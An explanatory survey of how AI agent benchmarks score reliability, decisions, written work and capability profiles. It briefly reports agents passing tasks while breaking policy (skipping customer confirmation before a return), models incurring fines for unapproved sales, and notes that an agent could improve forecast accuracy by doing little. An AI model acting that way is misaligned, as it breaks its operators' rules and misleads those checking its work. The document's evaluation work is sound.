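*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for a shop and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for changing a database, and a language model plays the customer. A program checks that the final database matches the only correct one and that the replies contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass despite violating the policy. For example, if the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, an agent that skips this step still produces the same database. Auditors later found faults in almost half of the airline tasks.

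To catch such cases, Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM judge read the full record of each run. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Each violation also has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the two combine into one safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with minor violations in 8% of tasks and an agent with severe violations in 2% both score 0.98 for safety, though a company would probably prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare, serious failures. For the same reason, it seems useful to publish the number of severe violations as well.

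*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a simulated export shop and fines them for selling without the required approvals. In the August 2026 results, MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines per run, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money even though it paid $2,900 in fines. Because profits can offset fines in the final balance, a company that cannot accept any illegal sale needs to know the number of violations.

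### Repeated attempts

The measure pass^k comes from Yao and colleagues. For an agent with an average success rate of 80%, pass^4 is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if every task is equally hard for it, and 80% if it always passes the same four fifths of the tasks. The real figure lies between the two. *LOGIGEN* (2026), for example, reports the results of its own model on τ²-bench's shop tasks, and they can be compared with the two benchmarks above:

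| System and test | One attempt | k | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop (June 2024) | 61% | 8 | 2% | about 25% |
| LOGIGEN-32B, τ²-bench shop (March 2026) | 81.6% | 4 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench (July 2026) | 73.8% | 3 | 40% | 58.8% |

The measured values are higher because failures cluster on certain tasks. This helps a buyer who can identify those tasks and give them to a person.

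Raising an observed pass rate to the power k overestimates reliability when there are few attempts. If an agent passes three of four attempts, this method estimates pass^2 as 0.75 squared, or 0.56. Yao and colleagues instead use the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt passed. Four attempts make six pairs, of which three contain no failure, so their estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate. For k = 3, this is the chance that an agent that has passed a task once would also pass two more attempts. Calculated from the E-Bench results, this chance is 80% for Kimi-K3 and 50% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

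Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Suppose two suppliers sell chairs at the same price, but one delivers on time with a probability of 90% and the other with 60%. An agent that picks the second has made a bad decision, but it still passes the task 60% of the time. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) measures decisions separately from outcomes. Its worlds are small enough for a solver to calculate, from what the agent has read so far, the best achievable chance of success and the chance after each possible action. The regret of a step is the best achievable chance minus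 the chance after the action the agent chose. In the example, it is 0.30 whether or not the chairs arrive on time. A hidden world determines whether the agent succeeds, and the benchmark reports the agent's success rate separately, alongside that of the best policy on the same worlds.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) judges an action against an estimate of the agent's own beliefs. For the agent that relied on D's expired quote, regret is $200 measured against the facts and zero measured against its own figures. Reporting both numbers shows that the error came from the search. The second number is only as good as the estimate of the agent's beliefs, which is easier to obtain if the agent has to save its figures.

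Exact regret is infeasible to compute in larger simulations, so builders compare agents with a strong reference strategy. In Business Arena, 15 models each ran a simulated shop ten times, starting with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. Average final worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pan and colleagues designed a fixed strategy that used only information visible to the agents, and it reached $436,195. They had also built the simulator, so the gap probably overstates what an equally skilled newcomer could gain.

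Pan and colleagues can also save the shop at any point and continue from there with a different model or decision. Repeating both continuations several times would show whether a decision was good on average, which a single profit figure cannot. They also checked whether the simulator rewards the intended skills. For example, buying on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude strategies, buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest goods. The intended policy won in all five tests, though this doesn't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought of.

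*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a software start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. It still ranks second, behind Claude Fable 5, because models are ranked by their best run of three. Like pass@k, this ranking credits a model for its best attempt, but an investor would care more about the bankruptcies. All runs used the same random seed, so much of the spread probably came from the model's choices rather than the market. A simple rule-based program made $15.8 million, more than any model, but Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many on the simulator.

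CEO-Bench also has a single difficulty control, a simulated competitor that raises customers' expectations over time. Weakening the competitor generally made the task easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and removing it made the task much easier. These tables have no CEO-Bench or Business Arena results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Results from one simulated business may not carry over to another. *EcoGym* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO, simulates a vending business, freelance work and a content platform. Gemini 3 Pro earned the most in the first two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the content platform despite earning almost nothing as a freelancer.

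### What simulations leave out

Some benchmarks test whether an agent notices an ambiguous request. CAR-bench, which *TRACE* (2026) uses to test its agents, simulates a car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. In some tasks the agent should resolve an ambiguity itself and ask the user only if it has to. In others a necessary tool is missing, and the agent should admit it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) measures how much value an agent loses, compared with a reference planner, by asking too many questions or too few. The builders of such benchmarks create each ambiguity and know how it should be resolved. A real purchasing manager may not yet have decided whether price matters more than delivery time, in which case no reference planner exists.

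In CEO-Bench, research takes weeks to pay off and mistakes show up later as lost customers. To get evidence sooner, Chen and colleagues made agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecasting errors than three weaker models. But an agent can make its forecasts more accurate by doing little, so forecast accuracy should be read alongside final cash. The delays also follow rules that the benchmark's builders wrote, so learning them doesn't show that an agent could learn how a real market responds over two years, where the causes of a result may never become clear.

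**Real stakes.** A simulation can attach a large penalty to a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining to answer scores zero. Answering is then better on average only if the agent's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty and found that the models fell further behind the best policy, even after adjusting regret for the size of the penalty. This is good evidence that they handled stated stakes badly, but weaker evidence about actual stakes, since the penalty was only a number in a test. Pan and colleagues add that their arena tests what an agent chooses to do, but not whether it can carry out the choice on a live storefront. There, a mistaken order costs real money and can't be undone by reloading the previous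 day.

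## Graded work: measuring content creation

A task in a simulated shop ends with a database or a bank balance that a program can compare with the correct one. A memo, slide deck or report has no single correct version. Two good memos could both recommend supplier C but share hardly a sentence, with one opening on the price table and the other on the delivery dates. A program that compared each memo with a model answer would reject almost all the good ones.

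Benchmark builders get around this by splitting the work into checkpoints and testing each one, asking experts which of two pieces of work is better, or giving an LLM judge a rubric. Recent benchmarks usually combine these methods.

### Checkpoints and four ways to add them up

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues) introduced KNOWS in September 2026. In its 110 tasks, an agent searches the live web and then builds a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's online office programs. One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games for a 7th-grade class, with a title slide in dark orange, five sections that each draw on one web source, and a closing summary slide. Each section's slide needs an image on the right with a credit beneath it. Gill and colleagues estimate that a task takes a person about three hours.

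Each task has four to nine checkpoints, which together contain about 25 yes-or-no steps. One step checks that a heading is bold and italic, and another checks that the bullet points match the cited page. A program grades a step whenever it can read the answer from the office software, and a language model grades most of the others.

Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j has Sⱼ steps, of which the agent passes kⱼ. KNOWS calculates four scores:

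- success rate (SR) = 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0
- average successful checkpoints (ASC) = (number of checkpoints where kⱼ = Sⱼ) / C
- average checkpoint fraction (ACF) = (k₁/S₁ + k₂/S₂ + … ) / C
- step fraction (SF) = (k₁ + k₂ + … ) / (S₁ + S₂ + … )

Here are two invented attempts at the supplier memo, with 20 steps in four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Steps | Passed by agent 1 | Passed by agent 2 |
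|---|---|---|---|
| Table of supplier facts | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Choice of supplier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layout | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **SR** | | 0% | 0% |
| **ASC** | | 25% | 50% |
| **ACF** | | 72.5% | 50% |
| **SF** | | 75% | 60% |

Agent 1 is well ahead on ACF but well behind on ASC. Because of one wrong price, it loses all the credit for the first checkpoint under ASC, but only a tenth of that credit under ACF. Agent 2 gave no reasons, yet it ranks first under ASC because its table is perfect. A builder who publishes only one of these scores is choosing whether a nearly correct table earns any credit.

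### What happens after the search

These are some of the KNOWS results. BrowserGym is an open-source scaffold, while Comet and Atlas are commercial browsers with a built-in agent.

| Agent | SR | ASC | ACF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym, with screenshots | 0% | 21.8% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0% | 21.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym, text only | 0% | 20.6% | 41.9% |
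| Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym, with screenshots | 0% | 16.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym, text only | 0% | 6.4% | 17.0% |

The table includes none of the models that now lead the field. Gill and colleagues deliberately left out Google's models because Google may have trained them on its own office programs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.5 points higher on ACF with the Comet scaffold than with BrowserGym, and screenshots alone added 25.5 points.

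Comet fully completed three tasks, all of them documents. The success rate understates performance on tasks with many checks, because one failed check fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each step would pass all 25 steps of a typical task only 7% of the time.

Partial scores can also err by overstating quality. One of Comet's slide decks had an ACF of 0.54, but Gill and colleagues call it a visual mess that nobody could use. Its ASC was 0.14, or one checkpoint in seven, which is closer to how a reader would judge the deck.

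According to the paper's title, assembling the work is harder than finding the facts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Comet passed 83% of the steps checked by exact comparison, 69% of those judged by a language model, and 65% of those that measured positions on the page (56% on slides). But exact comparison covers formatting as well as facts, and Comet passed only about two thirds of the steps that test retrieved information, roughly its average for all steps. Those steps are also graded from the finished file, so a fact that the agent found but put in the wrong column counts as a failed search. Running the task again with the facts supplied would show which part is harder.

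Of Comet's 939 failed steps, 17% failed before the intended check could run, usually because the content the check needed was missing. One missing slide can therefore cause the agent to fail the heading, citation and image steps.

KNOWS also mixes the capabilities. About a third of its steps test retrieval or whether the agent visited relevant websites. Only 8% test whether the text is faithful to its sources, which is the closest it comes to measuring the quality of the writing. A high ACF is mostly evidence that an agent can find facts and follow detailed layout instructions.

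### Asking experts to choose between two pieces of work

In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals make the overall judgement. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks. An expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks several unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the professional's.

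This method can capture qualities that are hard to put in a checklist, such as whether a legal memo would satisfy a partner. It is also slow. For the first results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour per comparison, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, nearly as much human work as METR's 2025 time-horizon paper required.

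Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they preferred it to the professional's in 23% of ratings. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. A win rate doesn't separate acceptable losing work from bad or catastrophic work, a difference that would matter to a company.

In the first results, in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best and won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave these rates:

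| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Once models win or tie five comparisons out of six, a human opponent no longer separates them well. Patwardhan and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested using stronger models as the opponents. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a different version of the test, GDPval-AA, in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compares models with each other. The result is an Elo rating, a scale from chess. The chance that A's work beats B's is

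P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Rasch formula with a rival's rating in place of the task's difficulty, on a different scale. Claude Fable 5 had 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,747.8, so Fable's work should beat Sol's about 52% of the time. The new scale leaves room for better models, but it no longer shows how a model's work compares with a professional's.

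### Rubrics and pairs together

Work that wins a pairwise comparison can still be wrong if the other work was worse. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that grades work using both a rubric and pairwise comparisons. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks in four simulated office projects, with nearly 2,000 source files that include thousands of emails and chat messages. LLM judges first mark each rubric item pass or fail. Then they compare the work with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

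The separate marks keep good presentation from masking a wrong conclusion. At launch, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. Fable 5 met every rubric item on only 3% of the tasks.

The headline number is one Elo rating that combines all three measures. To put the rubric results on the same scale as the other two, Artificial Analysis converts them into artificial matches between models. The rating doesn't show how often a model meets a full rubric, so a model can rank first while almost never doing so.

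In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with 1,811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Neon, had 1,697, and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. With a 30-point lead over Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 should win about 54% of comparisons between the two. Version 1.1 fits ratings differently, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June.

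### Does the judge agree with people?

A raw agreement rate can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the graders agree no more often than chance would predict.

In KNOWS, an expert who had not written the grading programs judged 100 steps and agreed with the programs on 82% (kappa 0.64). On another 100 steps, all decided by a language model, agreement was 89% (kappa 0.69). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50% in the first set and 65% in the second, so the seven-point gain in raw agreement partly reflects higher chance agreement.

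The same correction lowers GDPval's agreement figures. If graders rarely declare a tie and each side wins about half the time, the experts' 71% agreement with one another is a kappa of about 0.42, and the automated grader's 66% agreement with the experts is about 0.32. An automated grader can't be expected to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other.

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 150 everyday research requests with 3,546 rubrics. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks whether an answer did each part of the request, and the answer's facts and reasoning count only if it passes this check. Each part's weight is based on the task writers' estimate of how a user would rate an answer that missed only that part. A fixed procedure turns the results into a score from 1 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfect). The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.859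 between these scores and users' ratings. Weighted kappa suits ordered grades like these because it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The best system, GPT-5.4 with search tools, averaged 2.89, just under the "acceptable" level.

The user ratings behind the 0.859 were not fully independent of the subtask results. Han and colleagues sampled 300 subtasks and gave users the reports together with the subtask results before asking for an overall rating. People who have just seen which parts failed will tend to rate accordingly. The 0.859 is therefore good evidence that the procedure combines subtask results much as users would, but weak evidence that the judge found the right failures.

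A second check compared the judge with human annotators on the same 300 subtasks. On instruction following, the judge was right 96.5% of the time and the annotators 88.4%. But experts settled the correct answers after looking at both sets of verdicts, so they could have accepted a persuasive mistake by the judge as correct. Having the experts decide before they saw either verdict would have prevented this.

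### Judges that can open the file

Most LLM judges read only what the scaffold gives them. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can use tools to search the web, query a database or inspect the finished file. It contains 516 records of agents' runs on 155 tasks, each labelled as a success or failure. Judges are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge passed).

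| Judge | F1, reading only | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools raised the scores of the two models that had them by about 13 points each. GPT-5 mini gained most on slide decks, from 45 to 76, and on Word documents, from 48 to 72. That fits the KNOWS results, since layout faults are hard to see in a list of an agent's actions.

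Shi and colleagues conclude that tools let a weak model match the best judges that only read. Their table supports this for DeepSeek V3.2, but GPT-5 mini with tools still trailed Gemini 3 Pro without them. As a baseline for the scores, if half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that passed every run would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67. GPT-5 mini's reading-only score on slides is far below that baseline, and the best judge in the table is only about ten points above 67.

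The quality of the rubric matters as well as the tools. RAND, the American research organisation, found that grading with a single rubric reduced an LLM grader's average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. The best version did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Matching non-experts is a modest standard for the kind of work that professionals grade in GDPval.

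### Length, style and a judge's own family

A rubric that only rewards what is present favours long answers, because each extra paragraph may meet another item. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it reports scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The two-page limit in the supplier task also partly reduces this bias. A builder can measure the bias by padding finished memos with harmless text and regrading them.

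Style is harder to separate from quality, because a clear layout is part of a good report. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly and avoid formatting faults, and also improved its scaffold, its win rate against professionals rose by 5 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint files. Polish may explain part of this gap, but the two formats also come from different occupations and kinds of task. Style can also reveal the author. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name, so even the human graders in GDPval may have known whose work they were reading.

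Models also often favour their own answers, as Patwardhan and colleagues note. To address this, AA-Briefcase uses a panel of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The system assigns each rubric item to one judge, which always marks that item, so the panel doesn't vote. If every judge gave its own family a small bonus, a model from one of these three companies would receive about a third of that bonus on average, and a model from Meta or Alibaba would receive none. Publishing the scores separately for each judge would show whether this happens.

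DailyReport is a weak test of whether judges favour models from their own company, because its only judge came from Google. With search tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.63, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.79 and GPT-5.4 at 2.89. Any favouritism was not strong enough to put Gemini first, though it could still have raised Gemini's score.

### What makes a piece of work difficult?

For each rubric item, Artificial Analysis recorded the smallest set of files that a model must read to pass it. Among stronger models, the pass rate fell from about 55% on items that need only the instructions to about 40% on items that need five or more files. The number of files needed is a useful scale because the builder can calculate it before any agent runs, but it measures the difficulty of searching and combining facts more than the difficulty of writing.

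**Constraints.** Adding steps lowers the success rate even if each step is as easy as the last, as with the extra slots in AgentCE-Bench's timetables. The lists in KNOWS run from nine steps to 70, so its success rate combines tasks of very different lengths. ACF and SF don't fall just because there are more steps, so they better show whether extra constraints make each part harder. A long list can also make a task easier by telling the agent what to do. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

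**Expert hours.** In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as the time rose. Hours are easy to understand and cover the whole job, but the task writers estimated them, and reviewers checked the estimates. The paper gives two averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and 9.5 hours. The win rate also depends on the professional whose work is compared with the model's, who may put more care into a week's work than into an hour's.

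One difficulty label per task may be too coarse. In DailyReport, responses to requests for analysis scored slightly higher on instruction following and reasoning than responses to requests for information, but lower on factual accuracy. Likewise, a supplier memo that must cover the company's prospects over five years could be easier to write convincingly but harder to get right.

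## Benchmarks that report several capabilities, and whether the scores are distinct

Search, decision-making and content creation each have their own kinds of task and grader, so one benchmark can test all three and report a score for each. Several benchmarks report more than one score per agent. The meaning of those scores depends on how the builders assign capabilities to tasks, and scores with different names may measure the same ability.

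### From many metrics to capability groups

HELM, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2022, rates language models on seven measures, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. All seven apply to the same answers, so the scores describe the quality of a model's answers rather than the kinds of work it can do.

AgentBench followed in 2023. According to the review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), it tests agents in eight interactive environments of three types, where they have to follow instructions, reason, plan and act. Each environment requires several of these abilities, so a low score in one shows where an agent fails but not why. AgentBoard (2024) added a progress rate, which gives partial credit for how close an agent came to the goal, and a breakdown by skills such as memory and planning.

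GAIA2, from Meta, has 800 tasks split equally among five capabilities: execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and timing (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The tasks run on a simulated phone, where messages arrive and events happen while the agent is working. Another 320 tasks repeat some of these with added noise or with other agents running some of the apps. Each task counts towards only the capability its writers meant to make difficult. In results published in February 2026, GPT-5, which is now several generations old, did best with 42%, but no model led on every capability.

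An agent can fail a timing task for reasons unrelated to timing, for example by messaging the wrong person. The noise tasks are easier to interpret because each has a version without noise. The difference between an agent's results on the two versions measures the effect of the noise.

### Labels on whole tasks

*OmniaBench* uses the same ten capabilities and eight difficulty factors as AgentOmnia, and a task can again have several labels. The paper defines a capability score in two ways, as the share of tasks with that capability label that a model passes and as the model's average partial credit on those tasks. Different models could lead under the two definitions.

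The clearest profile comes from the four methods the team used to construct tasks, because each task belongs to only one of them. These are the success rates of three models with almost equal totals in July 2026:

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests over several turns | 354 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Requests in a single turn | 200 | 59.0% | 69.0% | 64.5% |
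| Selection, scheduling and allocation | 60 | 65.0% | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| Procedures with branches and loops | 30 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| All tasks | 644 | 57.1% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 368 tasks, GLM-5.2 passed 366 and GPT-5.5 passed 364. On the selection and scheduling tasks, which are closest to what this benchmark would call decision-making, they passed 39, 16 and 23 respectively. Each of these scores has a standard error of about six points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten-point gap on the branching procedures is only three tasks and may well be luck. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

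The team also sorted the errors of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by cause. Faulty planning accounted for 36.7% of them and violated constraints for 16.5%. Sorting by cause gives a reason for each failure, which capability labels can't give, but someone has to judge which of an agent's mistakes mattered.

### Labels on checkpoints

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 676 tasks on a Mac computer, of which 140 involve several applications. Each of those 140 has about four checkpoints, and each checkpoint has one of five labels: research, application state, content, file operations or system settings. A program grades every checkpoint.

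The June 2026 paper highlights GPT-5.4, which passed 97.7% of the file checkpoints but only 55.0% of the research ones and 56.1% of the content ones. The model got these scores in a basic scaffold that provides only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenClaw, another scaffold, adds a command line and a library of ready-made skills.

| Model and scaffold | Files | Settings | Application state | Research | Content |
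|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, basic | 97.7% | 90.0% | 70.7% | 55.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 90.7% | 30.0% | 54.3% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, basic | 81.4% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 90.7% | 60.0% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads on content creation by 40 points in the basic scaffold but trails by 30 in OpenClaw, so these profiles describe a model and its scaffold together. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about ability estimates from item response theory (IRT), which partly reflect an agent's scaffold.

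The gap between GPT-5.4's file and research scores also mostly reflects how hard the checkpoints are, since every model in the paper scored higher on files than on research in every scaffold. Some checkpoints only verify that the agent left existing files or settings alone. A small model that couldn't issue a single valid command in OpenClaw still passed 16.3% of the file checkpoints. A fairer profile would compare each score with other agents' scores on the same checkpoints, or put all the checkpoints on one difficulty scale.

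The published percentages imply only about 20 checkpoints for settings. Fu and colleagues made four variants of each original task, so the checkpoints probably cover about five distinct situations, and GPT-5.4's drop from 90% to 30% could come from three of them. The "content" label is also narrower than content creation. It means only that a program found the expected content in the result, whether or not a reader would find the text clear.

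### What one failure says about several capabilities

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks taken from real sessions on an agent platform run by the Chinese company Baidu. Reviewers gave each task an average of 2.28 capability labels, and 159 tasks span at least two of the five broad categories. A failure therefore usually can't be traced to a single capability.

Overlapping labels also make scores look alike. Content generation applies to 163 of the 200 tasks, so a score for it would be close to the total. An agent that scored 20 points higher on those tasks than on the other 37 would have a content generation score only 3.7 points above its total.

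Benchmark builders can look for such overlap before running any agent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) started with 18 capabilities and had two language models rate how much each test item requires each one. It dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed, and merged the rest into eight because some demands tended to occur together. If every task that needs a decision also needs a search, no analysis of the pass and fail results can separate the two abilities.

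In the supplier task, suppose an agent completes the search 80% of the time. When the search succeeds, it chooses the right supplier 70% of the time, and when the choice is right, it writes an acceptable memo 90% of the time. Its chance of passing the whole task is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. Other agents can reach the same total in different ways:

| Agent | Search | Decision | Memo | Whole task | Whole task if search were perfect |
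|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 56% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 93% | 60% | 50% | 56% |

If every task carries all three labels and the grader records only pass or fail, all three agents score 50% each on search, decision-making and content creation. A developer could not tell from these scores that better search would help agent 2 far more than agent 3.

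One remedy is to grade each stage separately. In 100 attempts, agent 1 completes 80 searches, makes 56 correct choices and writes about 50 good memos. But its 90% score for memos comes from only 56 attempts, probably on easier tasks, because the agent had to pass two earlier stages to reach the memo. Its memos on harder tasks may be worse. Attempts that ended before the memo provide no evidence about writing, so the grader should record the memo as untested rather than failed.

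Another way to measure each capability separately is to include tasks with different combinations of labels. Agent 1 would pass 80% of tasks that need only a search, 56% of those that need a search and a choice, and 50.4% of those that need all three. Dividing 56% by 80% gives the 70% for decisions, and dividing 50.4% by 56% gives the 90% for memos. This works only if the searches are equally hard in all three groups of tasks, which is another reason to measure difficulty.

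### Item response theory with several abilities

The Rasch model gives each agent a single ability. A reading test, however, may depend on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension, to take an example from Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*. Multidimensional IRT gives each test taker several abilities. With two of them, the most common version is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × search + a₂ × writing − difficulty)))

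Here search and writing are the agent's two abilities, and a₁ and a₂ set how much the task depends on each. Statisticians call this model compensatory because a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In a non-compensatory model, the task needs every ability at once, and the probability is a product:

P(success) = P(search succeeds) × P(writing succeeds)

Suppose one agent has search ability 2 and writing ability −2, and another has 0 for both. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and the difficulties are 0, the compensatory model gives both agents a 50% chance of success. The product gives the uneven agent 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, and the balanced one 25%. The product fits the supplier task better, because a well-written memo doesn't make up for choosing the wrong supplier.

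*BenchMIRT*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applies multidimensional IRT to language models. It analyzes the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to test general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The software had no labels showing which benchmark was which. The analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated it.

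Some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ question, about a grandson and a grandfather booking a taxi, requires keeping track of who did what. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the safe result. Its scores also followed general reasoning more than safety, and models that reasoned better got lower scores. Within WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts followed safety, while scores on the harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too much, followed reasoning.

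Ai2 studied single questions, not agent tasks. The two dimensions also depend on the benchmarks analyzed, which covered safety and reasoning. These were unlikely to reveal a third dimension for writing reports, so the result doesn't mean that language models have only two abilities.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes agent benchmarks. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to four abilities. The researchers named these fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering, after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each. The agentic axis rests mainly on three benchmarks of long tasks, including SWE-bench Pro. This separate axis is evidence that long agent tasks differ from science questions, but it covers all agent work, so the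 index does not score search, decision-making and writing separately.

Even these four axes needed strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that human experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every ability, and that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones. Their fit of the non-compensatory model did not converge. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often lack the properties of the human test data for which standard IRT methods were designed.

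### Do scores with different names measure different abilities?

Factor analysis estimates how few hidden quantities could explain the correlations between scores. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Researchers compare the results of either method with results from random data, because even random scores have a largest component.

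Most studies find one dominant factor in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so the category made little difference.

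Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines what remains of the variation in benchmark scores after the dominant component, which accounted for about half. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on agent benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests work on a desktop computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude.

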